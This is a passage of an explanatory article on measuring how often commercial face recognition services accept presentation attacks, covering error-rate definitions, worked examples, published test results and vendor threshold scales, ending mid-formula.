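# Measuring how often commercial face recognition services accept presentation attacks

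## What is a presentation attack, and which error rates describe one?

Face recognition software compares two pictures of faces and estimates how likely it is that both show the same person. Hernandez-Ortega, Fierrez and colleagues (2021), in *Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Face Biometrics and Recent Advances*, trace research on it back to the 1960s and describe its use today at border gates, in phones, and in online shops and courses. Companies sell it as an online service or as a software kit that a customer builds into an app. A bank that signs up customers through such an app has no clerk in the room, so a stranger can attempt a presentation attack by holding a customer's photograph up to the camera and hoping that the software accepts it. Vendors sell a countermeasure, presentation attack detection (PAD), and testers measure how often attacks succeed anyway. They publish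 the result as a percentage, but several percentages with nearly the same name measure different things.

### One selfie check, step by step

Suppose a woman opens a bank account on her phone. The app first needs a picture to compare her face with, so she photographs her identity document, or the phone reads the portrait from the document's chip. This stored picture is the biometric reference. The app then asks for a selfie, and the camera captures one or more images. Software finds the face and checks whether the picture is good enough to use. If it is too dark, the app asks her to find better light and try again.

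The service then computes two separate scores. PAD examines the selfie, sometimes together with other signals from the phone, and scores whether a real face is in front of the camera. The matcher compares the selfie with the reference and scores how alike the two faces are. Each score has its own threshold, which the vendor or the bank sets beforehand. The service accepts her if both scores fall on the right side of their thresholds. Otherwise, it refuses her or offers another try.

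Those extra tries complicate the arithmetic later on. In the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), which the industry association uses to certify biometric products, one selfie is a verification attempt. A verification transaction is one or more attempts that lead to a single decision to accept or reject. The vendor sets how many attempts a transaction may contain, and the transaction should take no more than 30 seconds.

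The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) divide a biometric system into much the same parts. Their joint standard, *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), lists subsystems for data capture, signal processing, storage, comparison and decision, and notes that a real product may lack some of them. PAD is not on the list. It is an addition to the basic system, which a customer can buy without it.

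Vendors sell face matching and presentation attack detection (PAD) separately. *Comparison Scores*, a documentation page from the American vendor Aware, describes a matcher that compares two samples and returns a similarity score. The customer sets the threshold according to the false match rate they will accept. Aware also entered two stand-alone PAD programs in a test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports that the test covered 82 PAD algorithms from 45 developers. Each algorithm received an image or video and returned a decision on whether it showed an attack, without having to recognise anyone.

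A "face recognition service" can be a matcher alone, PAD alone, or the whole chain. A matcher alone has no defence against a good photograph of the right person, because it scores only resemblance. Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues judge that without PAD, most state-of-the-art face systems fail against attacks that an ordinary person would spot easily. A bank that buys the matcher from one company and PAD from another has to combine the two results in its own software, so neither vendor's figure describes the finished product.

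### In front of the camera and behind it

*Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (ISO/IEC 30107-3, 2023) defines a presentation attack as a presentation to the capture equipment "with the goal of interfering with the operation of the biometric system". Ngan and colleagues quote an older wording from the same series, under which the attacker intends to interfere with "system policy". Both definitions depend on the person's intent, which presentation attack detection (PAD) cannot infer, as the FIDO Alliance acknowledges in a note to its definition of PAD. PAD can only classify how a presentation looks, and the same appearance may be an attack in one setting but not in another. For example, one attack category in the NIST test consists of people wearing ordinary surgical or fabric masks, which would count as an attack at a checkpoint that searches for wanted people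 and as normal behaviour in a hospital lobby.

Presentation attacks fall into two types, depending on the attacker's aim. In impersonation, the attacker wants the system to recognise them as somebody else, for example to get into that person's bank account. In evasion, which ISO/IEC calls concealment, the attacker wants the system not to recognise them, for example to get past a watchlist or open a second account under a new name. Impersonation is harder because the imitation must usually match the victim as well as pass PAD and the quality check, whereas an evader doesn't need to match anyone. A test report has to state which type of attack the tester attempted. The rest of this section mostly concerns impersonation, the usual concern in a selfie check.

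The object that the attacker shows to the camera is a presentation attack instrument, or PAI. ISO/IEC groups instruments into species, which are classes of items made by the same production method but based on different people's features. Fifty paper prints of fifty different customers, all made with one printer on one kind of paper, belong to a single species. Fifty such prints of the same customer would be a series within it. Testers compute attack error rates separately for each species, so the way they define a species affects the rates. Ngan and colleagues, for example, put printed photographs and photographs on a tablet screen under one label. By the ISO/IEC definition those look like two species, and a single rate for both could hide a weakness against one of them.

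In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds an image or video into the data stream behind it, so the service receives the file as if the camera had just captured it. The same fake video can be used for either attack. Playing it on a tablet held up to the phone's camera is a presentation attack, and the FIDO Alliance has included deepfake videos (in which software has swapped or synthesised a face) in its presentation attack tests since 2023. Routing the file through a virtual camera, a program that imitates a physical one, is an injection attack. PAD that looks for the edge of a tablet or the texture of paper won't find either in the injected video. NIST's *Glossary* for its digital identity guidelines uses the term more broadly, to cover an attacker supplying a program with any untrusted biometric information or media, including a falsified picture of an identity document.

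ISO/IEC 30107 covers only attacks at the capture device, so a presentation attack rate, however low, doesn't measure how well a service resists injection attacks. ISO/IEC's *Ballot text for NP 25456 Biometric data injection attack detection* proposes a separate standard that excludes presentation attack testing. According to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*, NIST's current guidelines add requirements for injection attack detection, and the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services against them, has published matching criteria. The FIDO Alliance asks the vendor of a selfie check to document its protections against injection, and the laboratory checks the document.

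### Six rates and their fractions

The false match rate (FMR) is the share of single comparisons between two different people that the matcher wrongly accepts.

$$\text{FMR} = \frac{\text{comparisons of two different people that the matcher accepts}}{\text{all comparisons of two different people}}$$

NIST's glossary entry *False Match Rate (FMR)* describes the rate as "defined over single comparisons", and a second version specifies that the samples come from zero-effort impostors. A zero-effort impostor is a person who claims another's identity with their own unaltered face.

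The next two rates, the false accept rate (FAR) and the false reject rate (FRR), describe the outcomes of whole transactions, counting all the tries that the service allows a person.

$$\text{FAR} = \frac{\text{zero-effort impostor transactions that the service accepts}}{\text{all zero-effort impostor transactions}}$$

$$\text{FRR} = \frac{\text{rightful users' transactions that the service rejects}}{\text{all rightful users' transactions}}$$

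In its version of FRR, the FIDO Alliance counts a transaction as a rejection if the camera never obtains a usable picture, which matches the customer's experience. People often confuse FAR and FRR with FMR and the false non-match rate. For example, Biometric Update's trade press explainer *How are biometric systems evaluated* gives FMR and false non-match rate as common names for FAR and FRR in authentication. It also abbreviates the false non-match rate as FNIR, which in the ISO/IEC standards is a different error rate, used for database searches.

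PAD has two error rates of its own. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks of one species that PAD classifies as real faces. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of real faces that PAD classifies as attacks. A bona fide presentation is a normal, good-faith use of the camera, even a clumsy one.

$$\text{APCER} = \frac{\text{attack presentations of one species that PAD classifies as real}}{\text{all attack presentations of that species}}$$

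$$\text{BPCER} = \frac{\text{bona fide presentations that PAD classifies as attacks}}{\text{all bona fide presentations}}$$

Ngan and colleagues write both as functions of a threshold $T$. In their test a high score means "attack". With $P$ attack images scoring $p_1, \dots, p_P$ and $N$ real faces scoring $b_1, \dots, b_N$,

$$\text{APCER}(T) = 1 - \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} H(p_i - T), \qquad \text{BPCER}(T) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(b_i - T)$$

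where $H$ equals 1 if its argument is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. The sums simply count scores that reach the threshold. Raise $T$ and fewer real faces get flagged, but more attacks get through. An APCER without the BPCER at the same threshold is therefore half a result, since a program that flags everything scores a perfect 0% APCER and a useless 100% BPCER.

If an algorithm crashes or refuses to process an image, Ngan and colleagues count the failure as a detected attack. This lowers APCER when the image was an attack and raises BPCER when it was a real face.

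The sixth rate, the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), covers the full system from camera to decision. It is the share of impersonation attacks of one species that the system accepts.

$$\text{IAPAR} = \frac{\text{impersonation attack transactions of one species that the service accepts}}{\text{all impersonation attack transactions of that species}}$$

Texts that follow the 2017 edition of the standard call IAPAR "IAPMR", with "match" in place of "accept". The FIDO Alliance states its pass marks for attacks as IAPAR values and requires the tester to keep presenting the item until the transaction ends. If the service never obtains a usable image from the attack, that does not count as an error, because some products respond to attacks that way. The 2023 edition of 30107-3 adds the relative impostor attack presentation accept rate, which is IAPAR plus FRR at a fixed threshold,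 so that a vendor cannot score well by rejecting everyone.

The error rates a tester can compute depend on what the product reveals. ISO/IEC distinguishes three objects of evaluation. A PAD subsystem outputs its own decision, so the tester can measure APCER and BPCER directly. A data capture subsystem combines PAD with quality checks, so when it returns no picture, the tester cannot tell whether it detected an attack or rejected the image for a quality problem such as poor lighting. The tester can instead measure the attack presentation acquisition rate, the share of attacks from which the equipment takes a sample of sufficient quality. A full system adds the comparison. An outsider testing a commercial service that answers only "verified" or "not verified" can measure IAPAR but not APCER.

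### The arithmetic on an invented service

Suppose a service allows two attempts per transaction, runs both PAD and the matcher on every selfie, and accepts as soon as one selfie passes both. A tester runs three groups through the service. The numbers are made up.

First, 1,000 zero-effort impostors each claim a stranger's identity. The matcher wrongly accepts 3 on the first selfie. The other 997 try again, and it wrongly accepts 2 more. The matcher has now made 1,997 comparisons. PAD correctly passes all five accepted selfies because the faces are real.

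Next, 500 rightful users each submit a selfie. PAD flags 15 of these selfies as attacks, and the matcher refuses another 10. Those 25 people try again. PAD flags 6 of the new selfies, the matcher refuses 9, and 10 people get in. In total, PAD has wrongly flagged 21 of 525 bona fide presentations, and 15 of the 500 users have been rejected on both attempts.

Finally, the tester presents 200 paper prints, each showing the customer whose identity the tester claims. On the first attempt, PAD classifies 22 as real, and the matcher accepts 20 of those. The tester then presents the 180 prints that were not accepted a second time. PAD classifies 16 of them as real, all of which it had rejected the first time, and the matcher accepts 14. The totals are 380 attack presentations, 38 PAD errors and 34 successful impersonations.

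| Rate | What it describes | Fraction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMR | Matcher, single comparisons, zero-effort impostors | 5 / 1,997 | 0.25% |
| FAR | Full system, transactions, zero-effort impostors | 5 / 1,000 | 0.5% |
| FRR | Full system, transactions, rightful users | 15 / 500 | 3% |
| BPCER | PAD, single presentations, rightful users | 21 / 525 | 4% |
| APCER | PAD, single presentations, paper prints | 38 / 380 | 10% |
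| IAPAR | Full system, transactions, paper prints | 34 / 200 | 17% |

FAR is twice FMR because each impostor had two attempts. Rightful users also had a second attempt, which is why the service rejects 3% of them although PAD alone wrongly rejects 4% of their selfies.

IAPAR is higher than APCER in the last two rows, even though an impersonator must get past both PAD and the matcher, because the rows have different denominators. APCER here counts each showing of a print, while IAPAR counts each transaction, in which a print gets two showings. Counted by transaction, 38 of the 200 prints (19%) got past PAD at least once, and the matcher stopped 4 of them, which leaves 17%. ISO/IEC permits either unit, since an attack presentation may be a single attempt or a multi-attempt transaction, so a reader has to check which one a tester used.

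The matcher accepted 34 of the 38 prints that reached it, about nine in ten. If that proportion held for all the prints, the service without PAD would accept roughly nine in ten of them on the first try. It might not hold exactly, because prints that get past PAD may also be better likenesses. Without PAD, the service's FAR would still be about 0.5%.

### What "false accept rate under attack" can mean

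Papers and sales material often report a "false accept rate under attack", a "spoof acceptance rate" or an "attack success rate", but none of these terms has a fixed numerator and denominator. From the 200 print transactions above, a writer could report any of four arithmetically correct figures: 10% (PAD errors per presentation), 19% (transactions in which a print got past PAD), 17% (transactions accepted) or 8.9% (the 34 accepts divided by all 380 presentations). A second species adds more choices, such as whether to pool the results. Adding 200 attacks with a tablet screen, all of which fail, lowers the pooled accept rate to 8.5%, although the service is just as weak against paper.

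The definitions partly justify the phrase. ISO/IEC defines FAR as the share of transactions with false claims that the system wrongly accepts, and a person holding up a print makes a false claim. The restriction to zero-effort impostors comes from the scope of the 2021 testing standard, which excludes people who deliberately try to subvert the system, and from rules like the FIDO Alliance's, which specify zero-effort impostors in the formula. Pooling both groups of impostors in the example would give 39 accepts in 1,200 transactions, or 3.25%, but that figure depends mostly on how many attacks the tester included.

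To work out which meaning applies in a document, a reader can first check whether the denominator counts images, presentations or transactions, and whether it covers one species or several, then check whether a matcher took part. If the test set consists of pictures labelled "real" and "fake" with no identity claims, the figure can only be a PAD error rate, something like APCER, whatever its name. If each attack targeted a particular enrolled person and the result was an accept or a reject, the figure is IAPAR or close to it. Some vendors now use the standard term. For example, iProov (2025), which sells face verification, advises buyers to ask a supplier for its IAPAR. To interpret the answer, a buyer also needs to know the species and the number of attempts per transaction.

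## Can a service with a low false accept rate still accept attacks?

A false accept rate (FAR) of one in 10,000 describes what happens when strangers try their own faces. The FIDO Alliance's formula for FAR comes with a warning that the rate gives no information on how a product would behave if an attacker "mounts a dedicated attack". To measure FAR, the Alliance's laboratories store the selfies that volunteers take during the test, and software later compares each volunteer's selfies with other volunteers' references and counts the acceptances. Because every input is a real face that belongs to the wrong person, PAD has nothing to detect, and the matcher never receives a picture of the person it is checking for. The international biometrics vocabulary, which the FIDO Alliance reproduces, similarly notes that comparisons between different people "do not accurately model operational system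 behaviour in the presence of impostors".

An attacker with a photograph of the customer changes the input in the one respect that a matcher measures. (Some attackers need no picture of the victim, but they work differently.)

### Why an accurate matcher accepts a good copy

Most modern matchers use a neural network that turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers, called a template. Mohammadi, Bhattacharjee and Marcel (2017), in *Deeply Vulnerable*, describe the steps for three such networks. The software crops the face out of the picture, and the network outputs a template of between 128 and 4,096 numbers, depending on the design. When a customer enrols, the system stores their template $A$. When somebody later claims to be that customer, the system computes a template $B$ from the new picture and scores the pair by cosine similarity:

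$$\text{similarity}(A,B) = \frac{A \cdot B}{\lVert A \rVert \, \lVert B \rVert}$$

The score is 1 if the two templates point in exactly the same direction, and the system accepts or rejects based only on whether the score is above the threshold. Developers train the network to produce nearly the same template from two pictures of one person even if the light, pose or camera has changed. A photograph of a photograph differs from the original in much the same ways, with slightly wrong colours, some glare and less detail, so those differences also have little effect on the template, and the network isn't trained to tell paper from skin.

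Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with three public collections of attacks that used printed photographs or photographs and videos on screens, and tried each attack only against the person it showed. Ibsen, Rathgeb and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Face Recognition with T-shirts*, list the results at a threshold set for an FMR of 0.1%. The three networks accepted 92.7%, 99.6% and 99.8% of the attacks. ROC-SDK, a commercial matcher from the American company Rank One Computing, accepted 84.5%. An older system based on hand-designed image features accepted only 36.1%, but mostly because it was a poor matcher that also rejected many genuine users at that threshold.

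The European research project TABULA RASA had already reported that more accurate matchers tend to be more vulnerable. Five systems are too few to establish that as a rule, and ROC-SDK, one of the best commercial products of its day, accepted fewer attacks than any of the three networks. The explanation is more plausible than the correlation, because a matcher that recognises a customer in bad light will usually also recognise a decent picture of the customer.

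### What tests of commercial matchers found

Other researchers have tried less ordinary copies of faces. For *A database for face presentation attack using wax figure faces*, Jia, Hu and colleagues (2019) collected 2,200 images from the web, each showing both a celebrity's real face and their wax figure. For *Custom silicone Face Masks*, Ramachandra, Venkatesh and colleagues (2019) photographed eight silicone masks with three smartphones. Each mask copied a real volunteer's face and cost about $4,000. Ibsen and colleagues printed 100 computer-generated faces on T-shirts and took 1,608 pictures of volunteers wearing them. They also list an earlier test in which VeriLook, a matcher from Neurotechnology, accepted every high-quality print and screen replay.

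The table's third column gives the rate at which the matcher should accept strangers at the threshold used, and the fourth gives the rate at which it accepted copies.

| Attack | Matcher | Strangers accepted | Copies accepted | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prints and screens | ROC-SDK | 0.1% | 84.5% | Mohammadi and colleagues |
| Prints and screens | VeriLook | 0.01% | 100% | Ibsen and colleagues, from an earlier study |
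| Wax figures | Face++ | 0.001% | 92.6–96.2% | Jia and colleagues |
| Wax figures | VeriLook | 0.1% | 76.1–88.1% | Jia and colleagues |
| Silicone masks | VeriLook | 0.1% | 10.1–28.2% | Ramachandra and colleagues |
| Silicone masks | Cognitec FaceVACS | 0.1% | 3.3–20.5% | Ramachandra and colleagues |
| Silicone masks | Both | 0.01% | 0% | Ramachandra and colleagues |
| T-shirts | Unnamed commercial matcher | 0.1% | 96.7–99.6% | Ibsen and colleagues |

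Face++, an online service from the Chinese company Megvii, is the clearest example of a service that accepts attacks despite a low false accept rate. At a setting meant to let in one stranger in 100,000, it accepted 92.6% of wax figures when the celebrity and the figure had been photographed separately, and a higher share when they had been photographed in the same room with the same camera. The 92.6% figure is the better guide to selfie checks, which usually compare the selfie with a document portrait from another place and year.

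VeriLook's lower rates on wax don't show that it resists wax figures. Jia and colleagues explain that it could not process some of the web pictures because of pose or image quality, and each failure counted as a non-match. A live service would probably have asked for another picture.

The silicone masks were the least successful attacks, despite their price. Ramachandra and colleagues found that VeriLook's scores for the masks largely overlapped its scores for strangers, so most of the masks were poor matches for the people they copied. That is not very reassuring, because the masks sat on stands with artificial eyes, and the researchers themselves call for tests in which people wear them. There were also only eight masks, and the results varied a lot by phone. VeriLook accepted 10.1% of the mask pictures from an iPhone X and 28.2% of those from a Samsung S8. The paper ranks VeriLook as the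 more vulnerable product, yet on the iPhone pictures Cognitec's matcher accepted nearly twice as many masks as VeriLook did. The number of attacks is also uncertain, since the text gives 593 attempts but the number of scores for the three phones adds up to 623.

The zeros at the stricter setting look more encouraging, particularly as both matchers still accepted every genuine picture, though those pictures were careful indoor portraits. The stranger rates were the vendors' own figures, and about 2,200 stranger comparisons are too few to check a rate of one in 10,000. VeriLook accepted 100% of prints at the same nominal rate, which suggests that a stricter threshold helps against a poor likeness but does little against a good one. How much it helps in general depends on the distribution of scores for each species.

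The T-shirt acceptance rates apply only when the system compares the printed face rather than the wearer's. Ibsen and colleagues cropped the printed face out of each picture and gave the matcher only that. In a live service, software first has to select a face, and the wearer's real face is usually in the frame too. Three open-source face detectors found the printed face in over 99% of the pictures, but in most poses they also found the real one. The matcher's acceptance rate was 96.7% when the reference was a different picture from the printed one, and 99.6% when it was the same picture. The "different" pictures were software variations of one generated face, with the age, smile, angle or lighting altered, and they may well match more easily than a passport portrait and a selfie taken eight years apart.

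*Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group on these T-shirts, repeats the earlier match rate of about 99% and adds a countermeasure. The method uses the whole picture to measure how far the detected face is below the top of the detected person. It separated every T-shirt attack from 152 ordinary pictures. All of those pictures showed one person in front of a plain white wall, a setting fairly similar to a border gate but much less like a home.

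Later work on masks has concentrated on PAD. In *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks*, Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) tested 28 masks of stretchable printed fabric against five research PAD methods. When volunteers wore the masks, the equal error rate ranged from 2.0% for the best method to 17.4% for the worst. This is the error rate at the threshold where a method misses the same share of attacks as it wrongly flags of real faces. The study did not include a matcher, so it does not show how often one would have matched the wearer to the victim.

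### Deepfakes sent straight to a service

A deepfake needs no physical object. In *Am I a Real or Fake Celebrity?*, Tariq, Jeon and Woo (2021) cropped faces out of deepfake videos and uploaded them to the celebrity recognition services of Microsoft, Amazon and the South Korean company Naver, which return a celebrity's name with a confidence score. They sent about 16,000 fakes from five collections and counted a targeted success whenever the service named the imitated celebrity. The targeted success rate was 33.1% for Microsoft, 28.0% for Amazon and 4.7% for Naver.

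The averages combine very different rates for different kinds of fake. In one collection, software had animated real images of the celebrity, and Microsoft's service named the right person 78.0% of the time and Amazon's 68.7%. In another, software had swapped the celebrity's face onto somebody else's head, and the rates fell to 21.3% and 10.7%. A tagging service that names the celebrity in an animated image has arguably done its job, which doesn't include checking whether the image is genuine.

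Tariq and colleagues also report a "non-targeted" rate, which counts any celebrity's name as a success. Naver's rate was 99.6%, but this is a poor measure of impersonation risk because the service returned a name for nearly everything, sometimes with a confidence of 0.01%. It often named an Asian celebrity when the picture showed a Western one, which doesn't help an attacker who wants a particular person's account.

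These results all concern identification, in which the service searches a database for a name, whereas a bank checks one claimed identity against one reference. The study's closest equivalent to the bank's check is a face similarity function, which scores two pictures against each other. Among the deepfakes that Amazon's celebrity search had failed to recognise, between 30% and 94.4%, depending on the collection, still scored above the default threshold of 80% similarity with the real celebrity.

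None of these uploads was a presentation attack in the strict sense, because nobody presented anything to the service's camera. The wax figures also reached the matchers as pictures from the web. The masks and T-shirts came closer, since researchers put physical objects in front of real cameras, but they too sent the resulting pictures straight to the matcher. Such an upload skips the capture app, its quality checks and PAD. It resembles an injection attack in that the file arrives without a live capture, but an injection attacker has to defeat whatever protects the app, while Tariq and colleagues used the upload function available to any paying customer. They and the others measured a match rate, the share of copies that the matcher alone accepts.

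### From component rates to the whole service

To get from a match rate to the IAPAR of a finished service, one also needs the APCER of its PAD. Consider a service that allows one attempt and accepts if the picture passes both PAD and the matcher. Write $A$ for APCER and $M$ for the match rate on the same attacks. Then

$$\text{IAPAR} = A \times M_{\text{pass}}$$

where $M_{\text{pass}}$ is the match rate among only those attacks that got past PAD. Component tests give $M$, the rate over all attacks. The two are equal if passing PAD has nothing to do with matching, that is, if the two results are independent. With a PAD that misses 10% of attacks and a matcher that accepts 90%, independence gives 0.10 × 0.90, or 9%.

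Without independence the answer can be quite different. Take 1,000 paper prints. PAD misses 100 of them, and the matcher accepts 900 and refuses 100. If the 100 prints that PAD missed are exactly the 100 that the matcher refuses, no attack succeeds and IAPAR is 0%. If they are all among the 900, every one succeeds and IAPAR is 10%. The general limits are

$$\max(0,\; A + M - 1) \;\le\; \text{IAPAR} \;\le\; \min(A, M)$$

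Either kind of dependence is plausible. A sharp, evenly lit print may be more likely both to pass PAD as a live face and to match the customer, which pushes IAPAR towards 10%. A blurred print may hide the grain of the paper, which helps it pass PAD, but also hide the customer's features, which makes a match less likely. This pushes IAPAR towards 0%. Only a test that sends the same attacks through both components can show which kind of dependence a service has.

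The limits on IAPAR narrow when the match rate is very high. In the T-shirt study, Ibsen and colleagues ran their PAD methods on nearly the same pictures that they gave the matcher. With a match rate of 99.6% and an APCER of 10%, IAPAR has to be between 9.6% and 10%, however the PAD and matcher results depend on each other (still assuming that the system picks the printed face). The matcher rejects almost none of these attacks, so IAPAR is practically the APCER. Even at that APCER, their best PAD method flagged 13.5% of real faces. With VeriLook's worst result on silicone masks, a match rate of 28.2%, the same APCER would leave IAPAR anywhere from 0% to 10%, and independence would give 2.8%.

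Published results sometimes depend on an unstated independence assumption. Tariq and colleagues proposed placing a deepfake detector in front of the celebrity services and report that Amazon's targeted rate fell from 28.0% to 0.50%. Their best detector was 98.2% accurate, and multiplying 28.0% by its 1.8% error rate gives 0.50%. Their other combined figures match the same calculation. The calculation also uses the detector's overall error rate, which counts real pictures wrongly flagged as fake, when it should use only the share of fakes the detector missed.

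This calculation works with vendors' figures only if $A$ and $M$ also describe the same species and the same number of attempts. Multiplying an APCER for paper prints by a match rate for masks does not give the success rate of either attack. If each attempt succeeds 9% of the time and attempts are independent, at least one of two attempts succeeds 17.2% of the time. If a given print always gets the same result, the rate stays at 9% after a second attempt.

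### The objection that these matchers had no PAD

A vendor could object, largely correctly, that the researchers attacked a component whose only job is to score resemblance, so high scores for attacks that resemble the target are to be expected. Jia, Ramachandra and Ibsen and their respective colleagues all label their results with the older name for IAPAR, which the standard reserves for the full system, although none of them ran a commercial service with its PAD switched on. Ibsen and colleagues limit their conclusion to systems with no attack detection or other safeguard. For a service that adds PAD, a match rate is only an upper limit on the single-attempt IAPAR, which could be far lower.

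Complete products are not necessarily safe. In *Exploring presentation attack vulnerability and usability of face recognition systems*, Hofbauer, Debiasi and colleagues (2021) tested commercial access control systems together with their liveness detection. Most ran on smartphones, and three were built into fixed installations such as door locks. They concluded that most of the systems were not secure and offered only the most basic presentation attack detection (PAD). Confidentiality agreements kept them from describing the systems in detail, so buyers cannot use the result to choose between products, but it is evidence against assuming that any PAD is enough.

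The objection doesn't apply to a customer who buys only the matcher. Their service has no PAD to stop attacks, so $A$ is 100%. Both limits in the formula then equal $M$, and the match rate is the IAPAR for a single attempt, apart from any pictures that a quality check rejects. A lower FAR doesn't fix this vulnerability to attacks, as Face++ and the wax figures show.

Such a customer can also work out how accurate a separate PAD product must be. If they want to accept at most 5% of attacks of a given species and the matcher accepts nearly all of them, PAD can miss no more than about 5%. If the matcher accepts 28.2%, as VeriLook did with silicone masks in the worst case, PAD can miss up to 17.7%, provided its errors are independent of the matcher's. Without evidence of independence, the safe limit is still 5%.

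The commercial matchers in the table date from 2022 or earlier. Vendors may have changed their products since, so the percentages may not describe current versions, which could do better on any one of these attacks. Accuracy alone is unlikely to produce that improvement. In the T-shirt study, the commercial matcher accepted more copies than ArcFace, an open-source matcher that Ibsen and colleagues also tested, at both thresholds they tried and whether or not the reference was the printed picture.

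## How does the match threshold change the result?

A matcher accepts or rejects a face by comparing its score with a chosen threshold, so the same attack can succeed at one threshold and fail at another. For example, Ibsen and colleagues, in their 2026 T-shirt paper, cite a study of silicone masks by Ramachandra and colleagues for an IAPAR of 28.20% at a FAR of 0.1% and no successful masks at a FAR of 0.01%. The 28.20% figure is the highest of the study's six results at the looser setting. Ibsen and colleagues call it the worst case, but people who quote the number can easily drop that label.

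Three earlier mask studies reported IAPARs above 78% for most matchers, at thresholds each research team chose for itself. Better masks, weaker matchers or looser thresholds could explain the gap between 78% and 28%.

A simple model shows why a stricter threshold stops poor likenesses, such as these masks, but not good ones. In the model, a matcher's scores for strangers follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Poor likenesses score 2.8 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and good ones average 6, with a standard deviation of 1. These numbers are invented, and real scores need not follow normal curves, but the pattern is general.

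| FMR | Threshold | Poor copies accepted | Good copies accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 28% | 99.8% |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 3% | 98.9% |
| 0.001% | 4.26 | 0.2% | 95.9% |

Cutting the false match rate (FMR) a hundredfold nearly eliminates matches for poor copies but barely changes how often good copies match. An attack rate for poor copies therefore means very little without the FMR.

### What the services return

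Amazon Rekognition, the face recognition service from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, scores the similarity of two faces from 0 to 100. AWS's *Comparing faces in images* gives 80 as the default threshold, but several of its code samples, which customers may well copy, use 70. AWS doesn't state a false match rate there for either threshold. Tariq and colleagues compared their deepfakes with real celebrities at the default of 80, so their result has no stated false match rate.

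In an October 2024 service card, AWS suggests a threshold such as 95 for identity checks and 80 for uses like sorting holiday photos. The testing laboratory iBeta measured Rekognition at 95 on six groups of people, divided by skin tone and gender. In the worst group, 99.99988% of pairs of different people scored below the threshold, a false match rate (FMR) of about 1 in 830,000. The pictures were sharp, well lit and unobstructed, so this rate is for easy conditions.

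AWS has also recommended a match threshold of 99 for uses including police work. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, tested Rekognition at its default settings. Amazon reran the test at 99 with 30 times as many faces, and Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) quotes an Amazon manager saying that the misidentification rate "dropped to zero". A high enough threshold can remove all misidentifications, but it can also reject genuine matches, which the misidentification rate doesn't count.

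Microsoft's Azure Face uses a scale from 0 to 1. According to Microsoft's *Face Recognition Operations*, the service returns the score together with a field that is true, by default, at 0.5 or above. Microsoft's *Characteristics, limitations, and best practices for improving accuracy* ties each threshold to a false positive rate: 1 in 10 at 0.1, 1 in 100 at 0.2, and so on down to 1 in a billion at 0.9. The whole list fits one formula:

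$$\text{FMR}(t) = 10^{-10t}$$

Microsoft's default threshold of 0.5 gives a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. Microsoft calls its rates theoretical, says they may vary in real life, and gives them only for the recognition_03 model. It recommends a different model, recognition_04, for people wearing face coverings.

Megvii's Face++, the service that accepted so many wax figures, recommends thresholds on its product page, *Face Comparing (1:1)*. The page suggests 80 or more for financial transactions and border control, 70 to 80 for ordinary log-ins, and 60 to 70 where convenience matters most, but gives no FMR for any of them. The online service returns thresholds tied to specific error rates. A developer's blog post, *人脸识别(二)调用face++api实现人脸对比*, records a response from the end of 2017 with a score of 67.485 and thresholds of 62.327 for an error rate of 1 in 1,000, 69.101 for 1 in 10,000 and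 73.975 for 1 in 100,000. That pair of faces would match at the first threshold but not at the other two. The thresholds may have changed since then.

Two other identity services also tie their default thresholds to an error rate. FinAuth's *Facial Image Compare* lists four levels of strictness, with risks from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, and the default is 1 in 10,000. Alibaba Cloud's documentation for ZOLOZ gives a default that corresponds to a false recognition rate of 1 in 100,000.

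| Vendor | Setting | Stated FMR |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | 80 out of 100 (default) | None |
| AWS | 95 out of 100 (suggested for identity checks) | About 1 in 830,000, worst group in a laboratory test |
| Microsoft | 0.5 out of 1 (default) | 1 in 100,000, theoretical |
| Face++ | 80 or more out of 100 (high-security uses) | None |
| FinAuth | 69.3 out of 100 (default, in a sample response) | 1 in 10,000 |
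| Alibaba Cloud | Default chosen by the vendor | 1 in 100,000 |

### What a score of 0.8 means

The order of match scores matters, but the vendor chooses how to space them. If a vendor replaced every score $s$ on a scale from 0 to 1 with $s^2$, and squared the threshold too, the matcher would accept and reject exactly the same pairs.

The same threshold number can mean very different false match rates (FMRs) on different vendors' scales. On Azure's scale, 0.8 corresponds to a stated FMR of 1 in 100 million. SAFR, another vendor, sets its threshold by the distance between faces, so a higher number is looser. SAFR expects an FMR of about 0.0004 at 0.67 and 0.0058 at 0.84. A threshold of 0.8 on that scale therefore lets in between 1 stranger in 2,500 and 1 in 170, at least 40,000 times Azure's stated rate. Scales that run in the same direction also differ. FinAuth's sample response gives a risk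 of 1 in a million at 78.0, while Microsoft's formula gives about 1 in 63 million at 0.78.

A score of 80% does not necessarily mean an 80% chance that the two faces match, although some vendors describe it that way. Face++'s product page calls the score a probability, but a Face++ blog article advises treating it as a model-specific measure and adds that 75 from one model need not carry the same risk as 75 from another. Microsoft's documents also conflict. Its transparency note for Azure warns that a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of a match. Microsoft's Face Check uses the same matcher, but *Using Face Check with Verified ID*, written for a preview version, describes the score as the likelihood that the photo matches the person.

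In a blog post on Face Check, Microsoft (2024) wrote that at a score of 90% there is a one in a billion chance that the person in the selfie is not the rightful owner. This agrees with the Azure figure for 0.9 but turns it around. The FMR is the chance that a stranger scores 0.9 or more. The chance that somebody who scored 0.9 is a stranger also depends on how many strangers try. If $q$ is the share of claims that are false, $a$ the share of false claims that the service accepts and $g$ the share of rightful claims that it accepts, then

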